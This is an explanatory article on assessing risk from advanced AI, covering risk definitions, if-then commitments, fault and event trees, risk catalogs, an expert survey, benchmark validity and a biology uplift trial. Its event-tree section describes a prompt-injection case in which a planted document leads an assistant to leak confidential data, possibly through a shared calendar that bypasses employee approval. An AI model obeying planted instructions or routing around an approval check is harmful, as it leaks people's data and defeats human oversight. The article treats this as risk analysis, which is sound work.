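# Comprehensive risk assessment of advanced AI, from model tests to effects on society

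## What a comprehensive AI risk assessment has to connect

AI risk assessment means finding out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be, in order to decide whether to release the system and on what terms. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of this work, and government institutes and outside researchers do some of it too. Most of the effort goes into testing what a model can do, such as whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software or coach a beginner through a laboratory procedure. Hospitals, regulators and parents want to know how people will be affected once a great many of them use the model. Test results alone fall far short of answering that, so a comprehensive assessment has to connect them to those effects.

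In this field, a "model" is the trained network, and a "system" is the model plus its tools, interface, safeguards and access rules. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that has run on a series of GPT models. The distinction matters because a company can add a web browser or drop an age check without changing the model.

### Hazard, harm and risk

AI risk assessment takes its vocabulary from older industries. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which draws many of its examples from nuclear power, begins by separating hazard from risk. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the ocean. The risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the *Queen Elizabeth*, though the hazard is the same. Harm is the damage that people, property, institutions or the environment actually suffer, which in this example means the drownings. Kaplan and Garrick wrote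 risk as hazard divided by safeguards. The fraction is not something to calculate, but it shows that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero.

To state a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? How bad would it be? The analyst lists scenarios and gives each one a probability and a measure of damage. With *s* for the scenario, *p* for its probability and *x* for the damage, the risk is the whole list:

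R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Multiplying each damage by its probability and adding up the products gives the expected harm, usually for one year:

expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Kaplan and Garrick distrusted that sum. Suppose one scenario has a 1 in 10 chance per year of doing $1 million of damage, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $10 billion. Both average $100,000 a year, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. The second is a tail risk, a very severe outcome with a low or poorly known probability, and averaging hides it. Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as the entire curve of damage against probability, and then as a family of curves, because analysts are unsure of the curve. Expected harm still lets people compare options on one scale, but assessments should also report the tail.

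The probabilities in the list are degrees of belief. Saying that something has probability 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. Such probabilities are meant for situations where data are scarce, so they suit AI, where the worst harms on the list have not happened. Kaplan and Garrick also added a line for scenarios nobody has thought of, and treated the years that had passed without one as evidence of how likely they were. That evidence is thin for a new AI model, which has a record of weeks, compared with decades for reactors.

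Standards bodies define risk differently. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast two international standards. ISO 31000, written for any organisation, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A delayed product launch is a risk only under the first definition. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. That definition is also the one that fits the three questions.

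### If-then commitments

Most developers use a shorter route than the full list. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes it as a commitment that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay release, or even further development, until certain safeguards are in place. The capability that triggers the commitment is called a tripwire. In the essay's main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model has that ability, the developer may offer it only in forms from which a determined user reliably fails to extract such advice, and must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, where terrorists are very unlikely to get them.

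The ideal test of whether a model has reached the tripwire would give determined people without expertise the model and some basic equipment, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in, or have a human expert play the part of a future AI over chat to see where advice helps most. As of 2024, they usually used a much cheaper test, a set of questions deliberately easier than the real task, because a model that fails those questions presumably cannot do the task itself.

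The argument works only when a model fails the easy test. A model that passes may or may not be dangerous, and models now pass. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that several developers' evaluations can no longer rule out a high level of biological misuse risk. This is a problem for a safety argument because the test then doesn't show how much risk there is.

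If-then rules still spread quickly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces them to September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied levels of capability to the safeguards each would require. Similar frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, and according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number more than doubled that year. If-then rules are appealing because people who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who think they will never arrive can sign the same commitment, which requires little more than testing unless those capabilities appear.

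But a tripwire identifies a hazard, so it mainly helps answer the first of Kaplan and Garrick's questions, what can go wrong. It leaves the other two mostly open, including how many people would try to cause harm, what would stop them, and how much damage would follow. The Carnegie Endowment's essay acknowledges that whether any such commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk. A capability test cannot supply those specifics, so they have to come from elsewhere.

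### One score, many risks

In this example, which uses invented figures, a model answers questions about medicine doses and gets 97 out of 100 right on a standard test. One hospital gives it to its pharmacists, who notice 95 of every 100 wrong answers. Then pharmacists across the country get it. Later, the developer offers it to patients at home instead, and they notice only 20 of every 100 wrong answers. Finally, pharmacies add a check at the counter that stops nine in ten of the remaining wrong doses.

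| Who uses the model | Questions a week | Wrong answers | Wrong doses nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital's pharmacists | 1,000 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Pharmacists across the country | 100,000 | 3,000 | 150 |
| Patients at home | 100,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Patients at home, with a check at the counter | 100,000 | 3,000 | 240 |

The first two rows differ in access, the next two in users, and the last in defences. The number of uncaught errors varies by a factor of 1,600 across the rows, although the test score is 97 in all of them. The calculation also favours the test, because it assumes that worried patients' questions are as clear as the test questions.

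Whether 2,400 uncaught wrong doses a week is a bad result depends on the baseline, the situation the release is compared with. Before the release, those patients asked search engines and neighbours. If the same 100,000 questions then led to 3,000 uncaught wrong doses a week, the model prevents 600 of them. If the patients already had a rival app that led to only 500, the release adds 1,900. The risk that a release adds to its baseline is its marginal risk, and a developer who can choose the baseline has considerable influence over the result.

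### The model, the system in use, and society

The figures in the dosing example come from different kinds of study. The 97 comes from testing the model, but researchers can learn what share of errors pharmacists and patients catch only by observing them in practice. Neither study would show whether people gradually stop consulting doctors, which is a question about a whole country's health care.

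*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, gave these levels their best-known form. It splits evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. The idea comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that developed after engineers found that checking each part of a complex system separately did not make the whole safe. In the paper's example, misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading, in what application, and whether a label marks the text as synthetic. Whether public trust in the news suffers depends in turn on things like fact-checkers and people's habits in sharing stories. Some harms are too slight in any one conversation for a study of users to detect, and become visible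 only across a population.

Weidinger and colleagues called capability tests "critical, but insufficient". Researchers can work on all three layers at once, without finishing laboratory tests before they study effects on society. A finding in one layer can also be an early warning for another. For example, a system that serves some groups of users worse today may widen the gap between those groups later. The boundaries between layers are loose, and the lowest one, capability, includes training data and content filters as well as the model itself.

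A few months earlier Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, had drawn one line where Weidinger and colleagues drew two. Working from workshops with some thirty experts, they separated what one can evaluate in a "base system", which has no particular application yet, from what one can evaluate only among people. The base system has seven categories:

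- bias and stereotypes
- cultural values and sensitive content
- unequal performance across groups
- privacy
- financial cost
- environmental cost
- the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content

The people and society side has five categories: trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the wider ecosystem and environment. Every base category connects to at least one of these. For example, a model that works best in English gives people in a region with another language a reason to switch to English, which can help displace their own language.

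The two schemes fit together fairly well. The second half of Solaiman and colleagues' scheme covers both the user and society layers of the three-layer scheme. The first half adds energy use and the working conditions of data labellers, which the dosing example would miss and which affect people even if nobody ever queries the model.

### Which levels get tested

Weidinger and colleagues also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and few studied users or society. Three quarters of the evaluations looked at text output. Even popular subjects had thin coverage. For example, of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 17% dealt with the association between binary gender and occupation.

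Three years later, Casper and Mindermann make much the same complaint. They call the assessment of downstream impacts, meaning what AI does to economic, social and political life, "greatly under-emphasized" in current research. They attribute this to the difficulty of being confident about effects that lie partly in the future and spread through whole societies. The people affected also include the estimated 6.8 billion who do not use generative AI. By contrast, almost all developers test capabilities, though with very uneven rigour. This is the judgement of a large group of specialists rather than a measurement, but many of them work in the laboratories and institutes that do the testing.

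Their agenda has four parts: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and making society more resilient when prevention fails. To assess risk, they want field trials that start small and expand in stages, as drug trials do, along with analysis of usage data and better forecasting. They ask for such trials on mental health, and for measurements of how common AI-made sexual images of children are and how they affect the children. Signals that are easy to collect can also help. One study they cite found that users of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT began talking much more about emotional dependence nearly six months before journalists reported the phenomenon.

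*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count of who tests for social impacts. It scores 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders, on each of Solaiman and colleagues' seven base categories. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and a 3 meant enough detail to understand what the evaluators had done. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap comes from how the sources were selected. A developer's report counted even if it left a subject out, while outside studies were found by searching for evaluations of that subject. The comparison is therefore better evidence that developers publish little than that outside evaluations are good.

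The uneven coverage in developers' reports is harder to explain away. The reports gave the most attention to sensitive content, such as hate speech, and only about 8% of them covered the labour behind the data. Reporting on environmental impact fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023, although companies had been able to do it before. In ten interviews with people from companies and non-profits, one interviewee said evaluations are run if they support adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator, and another said companies keep quiet about the environment to avoid looking bad. Outsiders cannot fill the gaps on labour and the environment, because only the developer knows whom it paid to label data or how much computing power it used.

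Reuel and colleagues scored how fully a report described its tests, not the quality of the tests. More importantly, they excluded the entire second half of Solaiman and colleagues' work, which covers effects on people and society. The most thorough census of social impact testing is therefore limited to the level nearest the model, and even there they found developers' reporting sparse.

### The order of the work

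General risk management already has a sequence, which Ziosi and colleagues give as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For advanced AI, the middle stages are the longest. Assessors first identify the harms and trace the risk pathway to each, which is the chain of events that leads from a hazard to somebody's injury or loss. They then test the model for the capabilities those pathways need, and measure how much more people can do with the model than without it. Next they estimate the probability of each pathway and the size of its harm to calculate expected harm. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found no agreed best method for this step.

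Assessors then have to adjust that estimate for deployment, considering who gets access, what they do with the system and what the safeguards catch. Next, they have to consider effects on society that appear only when many people use the system, as when half a country relies on the same wrong answer. They count benefits and avoided harms over the same scope, and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals offer one yardstick. Finally, they weigh the risks against the benefits and the alternatives. Kaplan and Garrick held that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that a rational person accepts one only for the benefits that come with it, and only if no other option brings the same benefits at less risk.

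## Finding the harms and tracing the paths to them

Before testing a model for dangerous abilities, assessors have to decide which harms to look for. Many start from a published list, and the largest list drawn from researchers' work is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it by searching the literature for existing classifications of AI risk and asking experts for more. They collected 74 documents that together list 1,725 risks.

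They sorted the entries by cause and by kind of harm. The causal categories cover whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether this is on purpose, and whether it happens before or after release. The kinds of harm fall into seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination, privacy, misinformation, misuse, people's reliance on AI, effects on the economy and the environment, and failures of the AI systems themselves.

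A list like this works well as a checklist. A hospital that has worried only about wrong answers from a medicine-dosing app will find entries on leaked patient records and on worse performance for some groups of patients. The list also helps people notice when they are using one word for two problems. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to a government spying on its citizens.

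But the entries are not all the same sort of thing. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" is a hazard, "increased inequality" is a harm, and "governance failure" is a missing safeguard. The entries can't be added up, because an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon could go under dangerous capabilities or under weapons. The number of mentions also doesn't show how likely a risk is. Multi-agent risks, which come from AI systems interacting with each other, appear in only 7% of the documents, but that figure measures what authors chose to write about. The list has grown from an earlier version with 967 risks from 43 documents, but its growth is weak evidence of how complete it is. Both versions average between 22 and 24 risks per document, as one would expect if each new document added its own list of risks, whether or not they were new.

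An entry such as "fraud" leaves out who does it, to whom, and what might stop them. Assessors need the whole risk pathway to estimate anything.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers have two standard ways of drawing such pathways. Both belong to probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods that became prominent during the Apollo programme and that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends both for AI.

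A fault tree starts with a harm and works backward. Take the dosing app from the previous section, again with invented figures, and let the harm be that a patient at home takes a wrong dose. For that to happen, the app must give wrong advice, *and* the patient must fail to notice, *and* the check at the pharmacy counter must miss it. The analyst then asks how the app could come to give wrong advice. Either the model gets a clear question wrong, which happens 3% of the time, *or* the patient forgets to mention something important, such as kidney disease, and the app doesn't ask. Suppose that happens 2% of the time. If the two causes are independent:

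P(wrong advice) = 1 − (0.97 × 0.98) = 0.0494

Patients miss 80% of wrong answers and the counter misses 10% of what is left:

P(wrong dose taken) = 0.0494 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.004

Including the forgotten kidney disease in the calculation raises the estimate from 240 to about 395 wrong doses in 100,000 questions. The tree shows a cause of error that the model's test score could not, because the test questions included all the relevant information.

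The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the pharmacy's checking software runs on the same model as the app, it may make the same mistakes. In the worst case, it misses all of the model's errors, and the 240 wrong doses from that branch become 2,400.

An event tree runs forward from a trigger. In a case that Wisakanto and colleagues discuss, an outsider plants a document with hidden instructions where a company's AI assistant will read it, hoping that the assistant will send out confidential data. Each safeguard is a fork in the tree. With invented figures for 1,000 planted documents, the tree might end like this:

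| What happens | Documents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A filter removes the document | 900 | No harm |
| The assistant reads it but ignores the instructions | 80 | No harm |
| The assistant obeys, but an employee refuses to approve the message | 15 | Near miss |
| The assistant obeys, and an employee approves the message | 5 | Data leak |

This tree has four endings, each with its own probability and damage, whereas the fault tree for the dosing app had only one. The company can also use it to decide what to watch for. With three near misses for every leak, employees should start seeing suspicious messages before much data has leaked.

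Either tree includes only the failures that somebody has thought of. Relying on such a list is reasonable for a power grid, because engineers know the parts, how they connect and how often each one breaks. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also find a route that isn't in the tree. For instance, if an employee has to approve every message, an assistant following planted instructions might put the data in a shared calendar instead. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

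### From the parts of a system to a rated scenario

They respond by keeping the trees but searching more systematically for what goes into them. On the framework's website, PRA for AI, they reject "selective or ad-hoc lists of potential risks". Assessors instead start with the AI system they are assessing, record its tools, safeguards and intended uses, and set a time frame, such as one year or five.

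Assessors then go through four categories of the system's "aspects". Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is the information it has on subjects such as computer security or biology. Affordances are what its surroundings let it do, such as browse the internet. Impact domains are what it could harm: individuals, society or the natural world.

Assessors take each aspect in turn and imagine it at its highest plausible level, with everything else held fixed. They ask what harm the system could do by being good at something nobody wants it to do, or bad at something people rely on it to do. Combinations of the two deserve special attention, since a system that plans very well but misjudges side effects may carry out a dangerous plan effectively. A deeper assessment also considers pairs of aspects, since knowledge of computer security, for example, matters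 more in a system with privileged access to a network.

Next, assessors trace the pathway in both directions. In the planted-document case, they work forward from the capability, which is taking in outside documents, and the hazard, which is that a stranger can write one. The assistant later recalls the text, and this leads to a breach of somebody's privacy. Assessors also work backward from the breach and ask what else could have caused it. An employee who pastes customer records into a public chatbot would cause the same harm without an attacker. Wisakanto and colleagues also list mechanisms by which harm can spread further, for example when many hospitals rely on similar models.

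Each finished scenario gets a severity band. For deaths, the six bands are as follows.

| Severity band | Deaths, at least | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3 | 700 | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4 | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5 | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6 | 500 million | A third world war |

It also gets one of nine likelihood bands, most of them ten times as wide at the top as at the bottom. To choose one, assessors multiply conditional probabilities along the pathway:

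P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying invented values of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02 gives 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. That puts the scenario in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the scenario would kill at least 700 people, its risk level in a lookup table is 4 on a scale from 0 to 9.

Wide bands suit events that have never happened, because assessors don't have to make up precise estimates. But very different risks can get the same level. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 700 deaths and a just under 1 in 1,000 chance of 39,000 deaths are both level 4. The expected harm is 0.07 deaths for the first and nearly 39 for the second, more than 500 times as much.

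The summary also reports the highest level in each group of aspects and doesn't add scenarios together, so a system with ten separate pathways at level 4 looks the same as a system with one. Reporting the highest level keeps the worst pathway visible, which an average would not, but it doesn't measure the total across pathways.

Perhaps the most useful part is the log, where assessors record their assumptions for every scenario, how good the evidence is, and how much the rating would change if a key assumption were wrong. Team members make their estimates separately, compare reasons where the estimates differ widely, and keep the highest one that still seems well justified. A critic can use the log to dispute one step without rejecting the rest.

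Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth for their framework, reasoning that asking the right question often matters more than the quality of the answer. The framework has had little use so far. They describe the workbook as an alpha version in initial user testing and concede that two assessments of the same system may not match perfectly. Experts who reviewed it liked how it breaks up complicated scenarios but wanted exercises to calibrate assessors before they start.

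### What developers list and what goes wrong

Few developers do anything so thorough. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2024. Model cards are the pages on which developers describe their models. Only 64,116 of the cards (14%) had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections still had the template's default text. After removing copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards. They used GPT-4o to extract the risks, checked its output by hand, and found 2,863 distinct risks.

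Some risk entries in model cards are precise, such as a warning that a model struggles with texts longer than 128 tokens. Others, such as "makes mistakes", would be true of any model. One card for a video model lists the risk as "outputs realistic faces", which names a hazard but doesn't explain how it could lead to harm. In one incident, fraudsters used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

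Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' risks with an earlier version of the MIT repository and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm. Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%). These matter in practice too, at 27% and 24% of incidents. The other five domains look quite different depending on whom one asks:

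| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economy, society and environment | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The most striking gap is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. Developers know their model well but know very little about its future users, so it makes sense that they describe the model's errors and miss how a swindler might use it when it works as intended.

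None of the three columns shows the true distribution of harm, though. Newspapers report a deepfake scam the day after it happens, but they may never report a slow decline in the quality of jobs. Researchers may therefore be right to give such effects a larger share than they have among the incidents. The developers' column includes repeated text, so a few widely copied cards can have a large effect on its percentages. Since each column adds up to 100%, a small share doesn't prove neglect. A developer who adds twenty notes on bias lowers the share of fraud, even if they give fraud as much thought as before.

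### Asking 272 specialists

If neither lists nor news reports show which risks are greatest, assessors can ask people who study them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their answers. The survey ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

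The questions covered the repository's 24 subdomains, and the specialists rated severity only for those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm that is hard to count, such as the global collapse of democracy. They rated each subdomain twice, once assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, and once assuming that both took pragmatic, cost-effective steps against the risks.

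With business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These are the average probabilities for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic steps |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
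| False information | 12.8% | at least 5% |

Even with pragmatic steps, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%. The specialists thought users and the general public were most exposed, and governments and developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for addressing the risks.

The 18 risks overlap a great deal, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. A race between developers could lead to the release of a dangerous capability, which somebody then uses in a cyberattack, and that one event would count under three headings. If the risks were independent, and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The chance might be little more than the highest single figure, 21.5%, if all the catastrophes were the same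 few events under different names. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one from the separate answers.

The word "catastrophic" also covers outcomes as different as a loss of $100 billion and the death of a million people, and the specialists could have had either in mind. The result is therefore not evidence that each of 18 risks has a 10% chance of causing a million deaths.

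It is also unclear whether specialists are good at estimating these probabilities. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with proven records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, although for a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths. When Saeri and colleagues checked the survey estimates against forecasting platforms, the two broadly agreed to within a factor of ten, but for a probability of 10%, that range runs from 1% to near certainty.

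The study's web page, MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. This is surely right if the figure is roughly correct. But the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the study's answers are averages of people's beliefs, and nobody can yet check them against a record of outcomes.

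The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because a panel that is too pessimistic about every risk can still put the risks in the right order. The order at the very top means little, though, because the average severity scores of the top five range only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth for severity but eighth when the whole panel picked its three greatest concerns across all the risks. The study is most useful for identifying the pathways that many informed people would expect assessors to examine, and for requiring an explanation when assessors leave one out.

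### When the most important pathway is missing

All these methods can miss a pathway, and a single omission can make an estimate of total harm far too low. In an invented example, a team finds 40 pathways and correctly estimates their combined expected harm at 12 deaths a year. It misses one more, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people. That pathway adds 100 expected deaths a year, so the team's estimate covers only about 11% of the expected harm even though the team found 98% of the pathways.

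Studying the 40 pathways more carefully would not help, because the total would still be 100 short. This can happen whenever the possible harms differ enormously in size, and the severity bands above run from a single death to half a billion. A sum over listed pathways is best read as a minimum, provided its estimates are sound. Comparing these sums between companies can also mislead, because a developer that searches hard will find more pathways and report a higher total than a careless rival with an equally dangerous model.

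Having two teams search separately and comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of how many pathways have been missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If one team finds 30 pathways, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. The teams have found 36 between them, so about four are missing. The number missing is probably higher, since teams that have read the same papers tend to overlook the same things. This method also doesn't measure how serious the missing pathways are.

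Incidents after release will reveal some of the gaps. Until then, assessors can include Kaplan and Garrick's line for unforeseen scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly advise an ample buffer for unknown risks. Its size is a matter of judgement, and a buffer that looks generous can still be far too small. If the team with 40 pathways had doubled its total as a buffer, it would have reported 24 expected deaths a year, when the true figure was 112.

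## Measuring what a model can do and how much it helps its users

Once assessors know which abilities the risk pathways depend on, they test whether the model has those abilities and whether users gain them by using it. Before release, they rely mainly on four kinds of evidence.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It suits comparisons because it takes few resources to run and every model can take the same one. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and adapt to the model, for example by rewording a request it has refused. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it is poor evidence of how common it is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report* that the results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many attempts they get. Propensity tests measure what a model tends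 to do when it could do otherwise, such as whether it agrees with a user who is plainly wrong.

Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who don't. Of the four, only they have a built-in baseline, so they come closest to measuring marginal risk. But "uplift" has several meanings. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND counts any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI institute uses the term for bad actors doing harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model, with no people involved.

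### What a benchmark score measures

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it names. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The paper splits each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one.

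A model can get a GSM8K problem wrong because it misread the question or made an arithmetic error, even though its reasoning was sound. It can also get a problem right because the answer was in its training data. Models scored significantly lower on newly written questions of the same kind, so some memorisation is likely. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they object to treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

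Other benchmarks are less rigorous. The review covers benchmarks from conference papers up to 2024, leaving out tests that companies built and released without peer review. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% included error estimates or statistical tests, which often matter. If one model gets 80 out of 100 questions right and another gets 84, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

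One way to check construct validity is to compare benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should give similar results and agree less with tests of other abilities. If a virology benchmark ranked models in the same order as a history benchmark, it would probably be measuring general ability.

Benchmark answer keys are sometimes wrong. Researchers who checked 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, found errors in 24 of them, and removing those tasks significantly raised every model's accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a search for errors in CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research. The search covered the logs of 45 existing tasks and 27 new ones, and the repaired version has 39 tasks. Faulty keys tend to make models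 look less able than they are. In a test for a dangerous ability, this could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

### Reliability outside the test

Even a test that measures the right ability may not predict how a model behaves outside the test. External validity is how far a result holds for other people, tasks and conditions. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers tuned models to sound warm. The models' error rates then rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors that included unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

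Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied one part of this gap in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The tests used the 26 valid tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and had the models rate their own confidence.

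An invented example shows why repeated runs matter. Two agents each succeed in 80% of their attempts at 100 tasks. Agent A always completes the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance at every task. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and then take the average. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. Over five attempts at a task, agent B's chances are:

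P(all five succeed) = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997

An airline that needs every refund to be right would much prefer agent A, because the airline could learn which tasks to leave to its staff. A criminal who can try five times and needs only one success would prefer agent B. Poor reliability is therefore a reason to worry about accidents, but it offers little protection against misuse when failed attempts carry no penalty.

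Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy rose a great deal. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

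These tests used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each. They show that an accuracy score leaves out much of what matters in practice, but they don't measure how often agents fail in real work.

### A trial with 153 novices

Biology has the best evidence on whether benchmark scores predict what people can do with a model's help. In early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether o3 could help a beginner at a laboratory bench.

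*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Each participant received four hours of training in using AI. The trial assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

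The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They first had to learn to measure tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the last was measuring RNA. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

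The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference, but leaving out the others partly undoes the randomisation. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share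 of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Because they chose this analysis afterwards, it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

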